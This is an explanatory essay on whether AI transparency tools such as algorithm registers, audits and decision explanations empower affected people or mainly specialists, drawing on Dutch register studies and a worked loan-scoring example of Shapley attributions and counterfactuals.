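# Whether AI transparency tools empower the public or only specialist auditors

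## What are AI transparency tools, and when does information become power?

AI transparency tools are the documents, databases and procedures through which governments and companies give outsiders information about their AI systems. They range from a public list of the algorithms a city uses to an inspection of a model's code. Calls for them multiplied in the mid-2010s, as critics complained that outsiders could not check algorithms that helped decide on benefits, policing or child safety. A 2019 survey of 84 ethical guidelines for AI found that transparency came up more often than any other principle, according to *State of the Evidence*, a review of research on the subject (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023).

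There is much less agreement about whom the information is for. Valderrama and colleagues collect several definitions, and two of them imply different readers. In a 2021 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Open Government Partnership, the information is for the general public, so that people can learn that a system is in use and demand answers about it. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a professor at Utrecht University, asks for results that people can understand, but counts a system as accessible once independent experts can inspect it. A city could therefore meet Grimmelikhuijsen's standard for access even if no residents read the information.

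### Five kinds of disclosure

"Disclosure" covers any information about an AI system that somebody publishes or hands over. Five kinds matter most.

An algorithm register is a public database of the algorithms that public bodies use. Officials write the entries, in principle for anyone to read. Suppose a city buys software that scores housing-benefit claims for fraud risk. The register entry might include the software's name, the department using it, its purpose, its input data and whether a member of staff checks the score. Britain has had a national standard for such disclosures since 2021.

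An explanation describes why a system produced a particular output, or how it works in general. The operator supplies it, usually to the person affected. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of an immigration algorithm that shows a rejected applicant for a residence permit what would have to change, such as having more money in the bank or spending more days a year in the country. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. It is easy to produce and follow, but it leaves out how the system weighed the applicant's case.

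Developers of AI models write system cards, which describe a model's abilities, the tests they ran on it and the risks they found. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023. Anyone can read a system card, but researchers, corporate customers and regulators will understand the vocabulary more easily than people who only encounter the model's output.

An audit report sets out the results of a structured test of a system or its operator against a stated standard or question. Auditors may work for the operator, for a regulator or for nobody but themselves, and whoever commissioned the work is normally the first reader. An early relative of the AI audit is the review of Pensim2, a British government model that simulates pensions, by the United States Congressional Budget Office. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) discuss it in *Transparent to whom?*

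Finally, an operator can give others access to the data or the model itself so that they can run their own tests. Access may be open to everyone, as when the British government released the code of its 2050 Calculator, a model of energy use and emissions. The operator may also limit access to chosen people, such as an embedded assessor, who is an outside evaluator with staff-like access inside an AI company.

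### The possible readers

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied American rules that force organisations to publish facts about themselves, from restaurant hygiene to toxic waste, and found that most name no intended user more specific than "the public". People then decide for themselves whether to use the information, according to their interests. This keeps a policy flexible, but it also means its designers don't have to ask whether any particular group can use the information.

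AI transparency tools might empower five groups. Affected people are subject to decisions that an AI system helps make, or are exposed to its output. The wider public has no personal case at stake but votes and pays taxes. Intermediaries, such as journalists, unions, ombudsmen, lawyers and campaign groups, use disclosures on behalf of others. Specialist auditors assess AI systems professionally and have technical training and, usually, privileged access. Regulators have legal powers over the system's operator. These groups want different things from the same document. For example, a claimant who has lost a payment wants it restored quickly, while an auditor wants the error rate across 50,000 claims.

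### Six steps from information to power

Empowerment here means the ability to change a decision or force an answer, not just feeling better informed. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) draws a similar line. It uses transparency scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where information is available, and effective transparency, where somebody can understand and use it. It adds that understanding should connect to a possibility of action.

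An affected person needs six steps to turn information into power: knowing that a system is in use, finding the disclosure, understanding it, judging the system, acting, and getting an answer that binds the operator.

In the imagined city with its fraud score, one claimant, a cleaner with irregular hours, gets a high score. The city stops her payments and sends a letter about "a review of your claim" that does not mention software. She concludes that a neighbour has reported her, so the register is no help to her. Outsourcing makes this kind of ignorance more likely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* points out that governments often buy their AI tools from private vendors, which makes it even harder for the public to find out what government is doing with them.

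Suppose instead that the letter does mention an automated check. She then has to find the tool's entry on a website she has never visited, under a product name the letter does not give. If a friend sends her the link, she reads that the tool is a "gradient-boosted classifier" and learns nothing she can use. With help, she might find that irregular income raises the score. To judge whether that is reasonable, she would need to know how many honest claimants the software flags, and whether people with jobs like hers are overrepresented among them. Her own file doesn't contain this information. If she decides that the system is at fault, she still has to write an objection before the deadline, with no money coming in. The city must then give a binding reply, because a courteous letter saying that a member of staff has looked at the matter would leave her payments stopped.

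If she drops out at any step, she is no better off than when the first letter came. Losses also compound from step to step. If 80% of the people who reach each step get past it, only 26% get past all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). At 50%, fewer than 2% do. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a decent register entry could have no visible effect on anyone's life.

The cleaner may win an ordinary appeal by sending in her payslips, without ever learning about the software. She then gets her money, but the disclosure has contributed nothing, and the next cleaner gets the same letter. A cleaner also does not have to take every step herself, because a welfare lawyer who has seen forty such letters may already know about the score. This is why intermediaries matter so much in what follows.

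In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. The press reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. According to Pamuk, the government gave the students no evidence or grounds for the decisions and did not explain how it used AI to reach them. Students could learn from the announcement only that the tool existed. Without further disclosure, they could not tell whether it had picked them out.

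### Why disclosure so often stops short

The six steps follow one person, while an older theory, the action cycle, follows a whole policy and includes the organisation that discloses the information. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) sets out the cycle. A rule compels an organisation to disclose, new information appears, users take it in, weigh it and act, and the organisation notices, considers its own interests and responds. The cycle can break at any of these points. Even a complete cycle may not achieve the policy's aim, so the paper distinguishes policies that have effects from policies that are effective. Shoppers who read the label and switch to biscuits with fewer calories but more saturated fat have changed their behaviour without lowering their risk of heart disease. An explanation that teaches claimants to fill in a form differently, but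 leaves a bad model in use, would fail in the same way.

Whether users act on information depends largely on whether it fits into decisions they already make. It has to be valuable to them, compatible with their routines and comprehensible. The main example in *Full Disclosure* is Los Angeles County, where restaurants must post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and they know letter grades from school. Early research found that restaurants with high grades gained revenue and those with a C lost it. Hospital report cards did much worse. Surveys suggested that most patients ignored them and relied on their doctors, family and friends. An entry about a risk-scoring model is much harder to understand than a food label, yet Fung and colleagues write that most American shoppers did not understand what "protein", "carbohydrate" or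 "calorie" meant on those labels.

The restaurant comparison also makes AI disclosure look more powerful than it is. A diner who dislikes a C grade can eat next door, and the owner sees the empty tables, but the cleaner cannot go to another welfare office. She is more like workers whose employers had to label hazardous chemicals. According to Fung and colleagues, those labels had little impact, partly because workers could neither easily change jobs nor make managers change the chemicals. Where users cannot leave, pressure on the operator has to come from elsewhere, such as a court, an election or a newspaper, which is why the sixth step requires a binding answer.

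The same research contains a serious objection to counting readers at all. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier products well before the labels became compulsory, because they expected a reaction. Toxic reporting also made many firms add up their emissions for the first time, and *Full Disclosure* allows that a firm may change its practices because of what it learns about itself. A register that nobody visits could in principle work this way, by making officials think harder before they sign off an entry, but only if they expect that someone might look.

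Kemper and Kolkman doubt that we can assume there will be such a person. They argue that an algorithm is accountable only if it has a critical audience, meaning people who are informed enough to assess it, willing to spend the time, and prepared to question what they find. The 2050 Calculator was open but lacked such an audience. Its developers noticed that very few people looked into the documentation. They also felt that releasing the code had made people less inclined to contest the results, as if openness guaranteed quality. This finding, from fieldwork on eight models in government and industry, is the impression of one model's developers rather than a measurement, but it identifies a way disclosure could reduce scrutiny.

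Expertise alone does not make an audience critical either. The Congressional Budget Office was well placed to review Pensim2 because it ran a model of the same type, but for the same reason it was unlikely to question whether that type of model was a good idea. Insiders' knowledge was also incomplete. One Pensim2 developer admitted to having "no idea" how colleagues had arrived at some of the model's parameters.

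Ananny and Crawford (2018) make the broadest critique in *Seeing without knowing*. They challenge the assumption that seeing inside a system means understanding it, and that understanding it means being able to govern it. They list ten limits of transparency, several of which concern power. Exposure has little effect on an organisation that can live with the shame, and it leaves individuals to find and interpret the information. It can endanger vulnerable people. It can also conceal, as when an organisation ordered to share its records prints out all of them and leaves the reader to search for what matters. Professions guard their expertise and limit what outsiders see. Ananny and Crawford also doubt that openness reliably creates trust, and they object to debates that offer only total secrecy or total openness. The remaining limits concern knowledge. Looking at a system is a poor substitute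 for experimenting with it, a snapshot goes out of date when the system changes, and even the makers of some systems don't fully understand them. Google's engineers, for example, had complete access to the photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, but still could not say precisely where the fault lay.

They conclude that accountability requires examining the people, institutions and rules around the code as well as the code itself. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often each limit applies in practice, so disclosure could still work quite well in some places.

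### Three positions

Optimists hold that disclosure spreads the power of oversight. They argue that people can't contest a system they don't know about, and that once the facts are public, anyone with a grievance or some free time can use them. The British government's open-data programme of the early 2010s rested on this hope. Bates, Kennedy and Medina Perea (2023), in *Socially meaningful transparency in data-based systems*, recall that it was expected to create an army of "armchair auditors" who would hold public authorities to account. Even if most people read nothing, a few persistent readers may be enough, and operators may behave better simply because someone might read what they disclose, as the polluters did.

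Pamuk argues that transparency moves power to a new class of experts. Technical disclosure gives laypeople too many parameters and calculations and too little help interpreting them, so somebody has to select, translate and simplify the information. Government officials often do not understand the systems either, so they hire outside AI developers to do this, sometimes the same firms that built the tools. Those experts then decide what counts as bias and which faults to mention, and the public has no means of checking them. Pamuk grants that citizens may still be better placed to contest decisions than under complete secrecy, but argues that they now depend on the experts as well as on the state. Pamuk wants governments to justify the system as a whole, including its purpose and how it distributes benefits and burdens, in terms that the public can argue about.

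A third camp accepts that specialists will do most of the reading and asks what would make them do it for the public. Bates and colleagues describe two proposals. Jonathan Obar would create intermediary organisations, comparable to trustees, lawyers and accountants, to which people could delegate interpreting complex information and protecting their data. Margot Kaminski wants outside oversight of joint regulation of AI by governments and companies, so that the public can see whether the companies have captured the process. Pamuk similarly allows that transparency can help if other mechanisms hold the experts in check. Whether such mechanisms can be strong enough remains in dispute, and depends on who appoints the specialists, who pays them, and whether the people they act for can remove them.

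## Who uses public registers of government algorithms?

Governments aim algorithm registers at the general public more directly than any other kind of disclosure. The Dutch government writes on the website of its national Algorithm Register that openness lets citizens, organisations and the media monitor it critically and check whether it follows the law. Most of the direct evidence on whether these groups use a register also comes from the Netherlands.

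### What an entry contains

Dutch public bodies that register an algorithm fill in fields set by a national publication standard. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) lists the standard's four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency has not registered it, according to *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 2026), a news-agency report based on an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant. The report still contains enough information to illustrate part of an entry.

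The general information section would give the algorithm's name, the agency, a short description and contact details. Under responsible use, the agency would explain the purpose, which is to help parents report changes in their salary or household on time, before they run up serious debts. A field called "considerations" is for advantages and disadvantages. One advantage is that more than 1,800 parents had accepted the offer of help by June 2024, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm. One disadvantage is that colleagues who investigate misuse could read advisers' notes of their conversations with parents. The responsible use section also has room for the legal basis and for impact assessments, in which an organisation works out how a system could affect people's privacy or other rights.

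"Functioning" covers the data and the technique, and the agency would have to state whether the algorithm is self-learning. The standard has no separate field for training data, so a reader may not be able to distinguish the records developers used to build a model from those it processes about each parent. "Metadata" holds administrative details about the entry itself.

Even a complete entry would give little help to a parent who wanted to object. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries, excluding city registers, and found a field for appeals only in the American federal inventory. A standard that nine cities developed through the Eurocities network covers objection procedures and training data, but using it is voluntary.

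### From two cities to national registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard the next year and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024. By then, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide, according to Peljto and colleagues.

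The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations. It held 675 at the start of 2025, when Amsterdam merged its own register into it, and passed 1,000 that July. By April 2026 more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300 algorithms, according to *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government's Digital Government website. The interior ministry was aiming for 1,600 by the end of the year. Das and Guha collected their data that summer and found 1,507 Dutch records, 133 British ones and 3,611 in the American inventory.

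A total like this is a poor guide to how much of a government's AI the public can see. Das and Guha compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a separate inventory of AI in European public bodies. They could match only nine of the inventory's 168 Dutch records to the Dutch register, and six of its 135 British records to the British one. Names and descriptions vary, so the true overlap is probably larger, but the two sources clearly cover different selections of systems. Das and Guha conclude that nobody should treat a register as a complete count of a government's AI systems.

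Governments also differ in whether they require AI uses to be registered. Of 36 countries that the OECD surveyed, 35 used AI somewhere in government, but only three had a mandatory repository of uses. Another ten had repositories that relied on voluntary contributions.

### Who reads the entries

*Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) reports on 43 video conversations about the Dutch register, held with 50 people in May and June 2023. ICTU, which carries out digital projects for the Dutch government, did the work for the interior ministry. A researcher from the register's own project team held the conversations and asked participants to click through the site. Eight conversations were with supervisory bodies, eight with specialists and academics, six with civil-society organisations, six with government bodies, five with businesses and only four with citizens. There were two each with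 journalists, politicians or administrators, and international organisations.

The study gives no visitor numbers, so it cannot show how many people open the register or how many of them are personally affected by an algorithm. It does show in detail where willing readers got stuck. The table groups some of their comments by the steps an affected person would have to take.

| Step | Comment | People, out of 50 |
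|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Letters with a decision should refer to the algorithm that contributed to it | 8 |
| Finding | I want to browse the full list, but I couldn't find it quickly | 27 |
| Understanding | The texts are hard to read and full of abbreviations and jargon | 28 |
| Judging | The number of empty fields is worrying | 18 |
| Judging | I want to see the decision rules and find out how an algorithm used my own data | 13 |
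| Acting | Contact details should be compulsory | 18 |
| Overall | The register is a good initiative | 27 |
| Overall | Its goals and audiences are unclear, and it succeeds at none of its possible goals | 31 |

ICTU's summary states that most respondents found the register clear, easy and reliable, which is hard to reconcile with these counts. People evidently liked the idea of a register more than using this one.

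Some obstacles were easy to fix. For example, a search for "parkeren" (to park) returned nothing, while "parkeer" returned results. Others came from the way the register is organised. Respondents pointed out that people with a problem usually know which organisation they are dealing with but not the name of its algorithm. Twenty of them wondered whether a register should describe the whole chain of decisions instead of individual algorithms. A claimant whose payment has stopped may not care which of five pieces of software contributed to it.

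Twenty-eight people thought the register was not yet much use "for me as a citizen". Each conversation involved one or two people, so at most eight interviewees took part as citizens, and at least 20 of the 28 must have been professionals imagining themselves in that role. If people who work with algorithms or public policy struggled, a claimant with no such background would probably do worse, but this is an inference, because the study hardly reached claimants. The team had also spent two days that January talking to visitors in public libraries, who had not come looking for a register.

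Far fewer interviewees volunteered that the register was of little use to professionals. Eight mentioned journalists, specialists, campaigners and administrators, and seven mentioned supervisors. But Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, found that registers had not become a tool for specialists. She interviewed 27 people at public organisations, oversight authorities and watchdog groups in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. The watchdogs and oversight authorities, who might have been expected to use the register most, did not find it useful.

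Part of the reason is that the entries contained too little detail for them. Peljto and colleagues report from her study that only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment. Specialists in the ICTU interviews wanted to test algorithms themselves, and many respondents said they would believe a description only if they could inspect the code. One compared this to wanting to drive a car hard round a bend before buying it. Many already had the code of an algorithm from Rotterdam, presumably the city's welfare-fraud model, so they did not need a summary of that system from the people who ran it.

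The register is therefore too technical for most claimants and too superficial for most investigators. Nieuwenhuizen recommends choosing one audience, and says governments should design registers for intermediaries if the aim is outside accountability. Another option is to write each entry in layers. ICTU's interviewees suggested separating basic, detailed and technical information, and Peljto and colleagues suggest attaching technical documents, such as a model's test results, to a short public description. Layers would make the register more usable for both groups, though claimants would still have to know that it exists.

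The clearest evidence of use comes from researchers. The register lets anyone download its contents as a spreadsheet, and 32 of ICTU's 50 interviewees suggested improvements to that function. Das and Guha needed such data to compare governments. Comparing entries can reveal patterns that no single entry would, such as the almost universal lack of an appeals field. But this is quite different from helping citizens question decisions about themselves, which the interior ministry hoped the register would do.

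Both Dutch user studies predate the register's recent growth. A register with 1,500 algorithms is more likely to contain the algorithm a journalist or lawyer is looking for than one with a few hundred. Whether the register gets more use therefore depends largely on what public bodies write in it.

### The quality of the entries

In October 2026 the Dutch central government published a check by its audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk, of 37 of its own register entries from ten organisations. The administrative fields were almost always in order, according to *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities. The substantive fields mostly departed from the publication standard. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost only advantages. They left the field for impact assessments empty in two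 thirds of the entries. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries at all.

The sample is small and covers only central government, so the percentages may not hold for municipalities or water boards. The more important finding is that officials reliably recorded an algorithm's name and who runs it, but struggled to describe how it could affect people. A claimant or watchdog needs to know those possible effects to judge a system.

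Das and Guha describe the same register more favourably. In the Dutch records that they could not match to the European inventory, organisations had filled in an average of 84% of the available fields. The two results are compatible, because Das and Guha counted whether a field contained anything, while the auditors read what was in it. A "considerations" field containing only praise counts as complete for Das and Guha but as a failure for the auditors. Similarly, the British records were almost 100% complete, but this shows only that departments answered the questions in the standard.

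Asking agencies more questions doesn't guarantee more answers. The American inventory covered 21 of the 23 topics that Das and Guha looked for, more than any other, but agencies filled in only 55% of the fields on average and often skipped the one about appeals. A government can get a higher completion rate by asking for less. Argentina's inventory was complete, but it covered only five topics.

Germany has no national register, but two platforms serve part of the purpose. Peljto and colleagues tested them against a checklist from Lorenz's proposal for a German register, marking each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to check from outside. One platform, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), covers public administration and had 115 active systems in May 2026. It has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty, without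 explanation, for every system they analysed. It also classifies systems by risk without publishing the reasoning. The other platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, lists 1,305 AI projects from research and industry and gives no risk information.

Neither platform had a forum where people could ask questions about an entry or report a mistake. Peljto and colleagues think the marketplace mainly helps public bodies find out what others are doing. The gaps seem less like failures for that purpose, since an official who wants to reuse a translation tool has little need for a rights assessment. The checklist also weighs every item equally, so a missing logo lowers the score as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights, which makes the specific gaps better evidence than any overall score.

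### What governments leave out

The most basic criticism of registers is that they leave systems out. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen made this criticism early on, in *Dutch Comfort* (2021). According to Peljto and colleagues, Cath and Jansen found that Amsterdam and Helsinki had registered mostly "uncontentious" municipal uses of AI and left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. They called such choices political and warned of "ethics theater", in which a visible but hollow measure gives people the impression that someone is keeping watch. Someone who browsed a register full of parking tools could be reassured about a government whose riskiest systems were not listed.

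Nieuwenhuizen confirmed that Dutch organisations disclose selectively, and more than half of municipalities had registered nothing when she did her research. Seven of ICTU's interviewees gave as one reason that publishing a sensitive algorithm mainly brings an organisation questions and trouble.

The government has also moved its deadlines for registering algorithms. In July 2023 it promised to register at least the high-risk algorithms during 2025, according to the ministerial letter *Voortgang vulling algoritmeregister mei 2025* (2025). In June 2025 the climate ministry, the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei (2025), told parliament that none of its organisations had an algorithm in the register. The deadline for algorithms that central government uses to select people for checks is now the end of 2026, according to DG Digitaliseringsbeleid's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten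 digitalisering* (2026), a letter to parliament from the department for digital policy.

Some omissions are accidental. Five of the ten organisations in the October 2026 audit had no procedure for registering algorithms bought from suppliers, and two of them called this a blind spot. It was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register a system, and the auditors advised the interior ministry to settle the question. It matters especially to municipalities because they buy so much of their software.

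Governments also withhold information to stop people from gaming a system. In November 2025 the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that organisations may leave out some risk-selection algorithms, or publish entries without the indicators that fraudsters could manipulate. Organisations must be able to justify either choice. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, ACM, told Digital Government that it describes some algorithms only in broad terms because details of its sources and methods could help the companies it supervises.

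The argument is strong where people can easily change what an algorithm measures. A company that knew which pricing pattern triggered an investigation could avoid that pattern and keep breaking the rules. The argument is weaker for characteristics such as age or family size, which a claimant cannot change to escape a check. Yet the indicators are also the information a wrongly selected claimant most needs. For the cleaner in the previous section, an entry that omitted irregular income would hide the most likely reason for her high score. An oversight body with confidential access could examine the indicators for her without publishing them, but she would have to rely on its judgement.

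The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go in a non-public section. The people these systems affect often face the most serious consequences and have the fewest alternatives. The database was not yet available when Peljto and colleagues did their audit in 2026, so nobody could yet judge how the public section works in practice.

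The scope of the EU's registers also depends on how AI is defined. In February 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines that list linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods, as examples of techniques that do not count as AI. Researchers who surveyed the registers worry that simple scoring or eligibility rules could go unregistered for the same reason. Such rules can harm a claimant as much as a neural network can. National registers can avoid this gap by covering algorithms in general instead of copying the EU definition.

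In May 2025 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, reported serious flaws in Persoonlijk begeleiden, the algorithm for finding parents who may need help. It worried that the agency could use what parents shared with their advisers for supervision or fraud detection. On 5 December 2026 Dagblad010 relayed de Volkskrant's finding that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. The public therefore learned about the problem from professional auditors and a newspaper. Registration might have helped parents, because they could accept or refuse the offer of help, and some might have been more careful about what they told an adviser if they had known who could read the notes. But an entry would have warned them only if the agency had been frank about the disadvantages, which the audited organisations seldom were.

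### The effect on officials

Registers may still do some good even if nobody reads them. Nieuwenhuizen describes how registering might discipline organisations, because civil servants filling in the form have to ask whether a system is justified, what law permits it and how they manage its risks. She concludes that registers do not yet give outsiders meaningful transparency, but that ticking the boxes is worthwhile for the organisations that do it. Peljto and colleagues report similar findings from six case studies at Dutch public organisations, and some of ICTU's interviewees had also noticed that registration raised awareness inside organisations.

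Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights and ethics team, told Digital Government that being open about an algorithm pushes an organisation to stay critical and keep checking its processes against the law. Suzie Kewal, who heads algorithm policy at the interior ministry, sees registration as the start of a conversation, for example about whether the organisation should stop using a system.

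American polluters also learned something from compiling their own figures, but they expected the figures to anger readers. Dutch officials have less reason to expect anger, because few people seem to study the register entries closely. The evidence that registers make officials more disciplined also comes largely from people who run or fill in registers, and they have an interest in thinking the work worthwhile.

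The October 2026 audit offers a partial check on officials' accounts. If the form reliably made them weigh a system's drawbacks, the entries would probably list more drawbacks under "considerations". Officials may have discussed the drawbacks internally and left them out of the public text, in which case the register improved the decision but misled readers about it. Or they may never have discussed them. An outsider cannot tell which from the entry. This is a serious weakness of relying on an internal effect, because the public has to take the officials' word that it occurred.

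A register also imposes discipline only on the systems that an organisation lists. Officials who expect trouble over a sensitive algorithm can leave it out, which avoids both the trouble and the reflection that listing it would prompt. A legal duty to register algorithms would make that harder.

### From public register to professional audit

In January 2025 members of the Dutch parliament asked the government to consider a duty to register algorithms, which more than half of ICTU's interviewees had favoured. State secretary Van Marum replied in an interior ministry letter of 9 September 2025 that it was too early for one (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The register had grown to 1,000 algorithms, departments had promised to register their high-risk AI, and public bodies were becoming more aware of the issues. Van Marum wrote that the register was primarily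 for citizens but was increasingly useful to public bodies, supervisors and academics.

The letter sets out a plan for auditing instead of a duty. The government would turn its existing Algorithm Framework, a collection of rules and guidance for using algorithms responsibly, into standards precise enough for an independent IT auditor to test. The auditor would compare an organisation's systems, processes and controls with the standards and give a judgement in an audit statement. The organisation's leaders would answer for that statement to elected representatives, such as a municipal council. The ministry calls this horizontal supervision. It would provide a basis for vertical supervision by central regulators, coordinated by the Dutch data protection authority. The ministry asked a government centre for information security and privacy to work out the standards with the IT auditing profession.

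Under this plan, specialists write the standards and test algorithms against them, and the public takes part through elected representatives. This has advantages over expecting residents to read 1,500 entries. An auditor can investigate beyond the published form and ask for the impact assessment that the organisation left out. A councillor gets a verdict instead of a technical description and has the authority to demand an answer from the people in charge. Someone might also find a fault in the fraud score before it affects the cleaner.

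An audit statement also covers only whether an organisation meets the standards, while residents may object to a lawful, well-documented system because they don't want the city to score claimants at all. Councillors can raise that objection, but only if they know about the system and look beyond a favourable verdict. An organisation's overall compliance also doesn't show whether it treated a particular claimant correctly. The data protection authority (AP) has urged the government to invest in both the register and the framework, which suggests that it doesn't see one as a replacement for the other.

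So far the framework has had trouble reaching even its professional users. The Auditdienst Rijk evaluated it at eight central government organisations, including the tax administration and the child protection board, and reported in October 2026 alongside its check of the register. Six of the eight had barely known the framework beforehand, Gemeente.nu reports, and staff who build and manage algorithms found it too complex. Only three organisations could largely demonstrate that their algorithm complied with data protection law, and only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The framework also concentrated on AI and gave less attention to other algorithms, such as the automated risk selection that decides which claimants to check. The auditors proposed a decision tree to show organisations which requirements apply to their kind of algorithm.

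Kathmann and Six Dijkstra, both members of parliament, had meanwhile proposed a motion that came much closer to what an affected person needs. It called on the government to inform people whenever partly or fully automated risk selection had led to a decision about them. The letter to the person was to mention this clearly and list every way to object or complain. People would then complete the first step, learning that a system is in use, when the information matters to them. Eight of ICTU's interviewees had wanted much the same in 2023. In July 2026 DG Digitaliseringsbeleid answered that general information would appear in the register and in organisations' privacy statements by the end of the year. The government would wait for a study of algorithmic decisions and administrative law before deciding whether to tell people individually.

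## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even if the Dutch government told people individually that an algorithm had contributed to a decision, they would still want to know why the decision went against them. An explanation could help them feel informed, understand the system, trust it, or change the decision. But people can feel informed by an explanation they have misunderstood, and they can understand a system or trust it without doing both. Even people who feel informed, understand the system and trust it may have no way to change the decision. Most experiments measure only one or two of these four outcomes, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

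### Two explanations of the same refusal

There are two main ways to explain a single decision. A feature attribution assigns each fact, or "feature", used in the decision a share of the result. A counterfactual, like the one Pamuk describes for residence permits, identifies the smallest change to those facts that would have reversed the decision.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. Every applicant starts with 40. The model adds 10 points for each €1,000 of monthly income, then subtracts 2 for each €1,000 of debt and 8 for each missed payment. It subtracts another 6 from applicants who have missed a payment and also owe more than €5,000. A bus driver who earns €2,500 a month, owes €6,000 and has missed one payment scores 40 + 25 − 12 − 8 − 6 = 39, so the bank refuses him.

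An attribution has to compare the driver with a reference, such as an applicant who earns €3,000, owes €4,000 and has never missed a payment. Her score of 62 is 23 points higher than his. To explain the difference, a programmer could replace her facts with his one at a time and note how far the score falls at each step. But the result depends on the order. Replacing her debt with his lowers the score by 4 points if it happens first, but by 10 if his missed payment is already in place, because the change then triggers the extra penalty.

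The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. It averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here φᵢ is the share of feature i, n is the number of features, S is a group of features that the programmer has already replaced, and v(S) is the score after those replacements. The sum runs over every group that leaves out i, including the empty group. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the driver's debt, the formula gives ⅓(−4) + ⅙(−4) + ⅙(−10) + ⅓(−10) = −7. His missed payment gets −11 and his income −5, and the three shares add up to −23. The formula splits the 6-point penalty that debt and the missed payment cause together equally between them.

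A widely used tool called SHAP shows these attributions as charts. Real models may have dozens of features, and each added feature doubles the number of groups of features, so such tools often estimate the values.

The result also depends on the choice of reference. The driver's income would count as +5 instead of −5 if he were compared with someone who earned €2,000 a month, although neither he nor the model had changed. A bank that chooses the reference can therefore present the same income as a strength or a weakness.

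A counterfactual doesn't need a reference applicant. If x is the driver's data and f(x) is his score, the bank looks for the x′ with the smallest distance d(x, x′) for which f(x′) is at least 50. The table shows the attribution for each of his features and the change in that feature alone that would get him the loan.

| Feature | Driver | Reference applicant | Attribution | Change that reverses the decision |
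|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,500 | €3,000 | −5 | Earn €1,100 more |
| Debt | €6,000 | €4,000 | −7 | Owe €2,500 less |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −11 | Have none on record |

To find the smallest of these changes, the bank has to compare euros of income with euros of debt. It could divide each change by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. If the typical variation is €1,000 for income, €5,000 for debt and one missed payment, the changes measure 1.1, 0.5 and 1. The change in debt is the smallest, so a bank that considers one feature at a time would write to the driver that it would have approved his loan if he had owed €3,500.

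This definition of "smallest" comes from statistics about other applicants and may not suit the driver, who might find it easier to work extra shifts than to save €2,500. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) tested how much this matters by giving 41 people pairs of recommendations for rejected loan applications. The researchers weighted one recommendation in each pair by the priorities the participant had revealed in an earlier session. Thirty-one participants preferred the personalised version in at least 70% of the scenarios.

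### What the driver can do with each explanation

If the missed payment is a mistake in the bank's records, the driver can easily spot it in the attribution, where it is the largest item. Correcting the record would raise his score to 53 and get him the loan. The counterfactual letter mentions only his debt. With that letter, he could borrow from his sister to pay off €2,500, get the loan on his second attempt and never discover the mistake.

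If the records are correct and he wants to qualify next time, the counterfactual is much more useful because it gives him a target. The attribution of −7 for debt does not show how much he should repay. Repaying the first €1,000 would gain him 8 points, because it removes the extra penalty, while the next €1,500 would gain him only 3.

The target may still mislead him. A counterfactual shows only that the model would approve one particular set of data, but an applicant reads it as advice. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that this reading can be wrong when the model is complex. In the simple model above, anyone who would get the loan with a debt of €3,500 would also get it with €3,000, but a complex model might approve someone at €3,500 and reject the same person at €3,000. The driver's circumstances may also change while he saves,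 for example if he loses his overtime, and the bank may have replaced the model by the time he reapplies.

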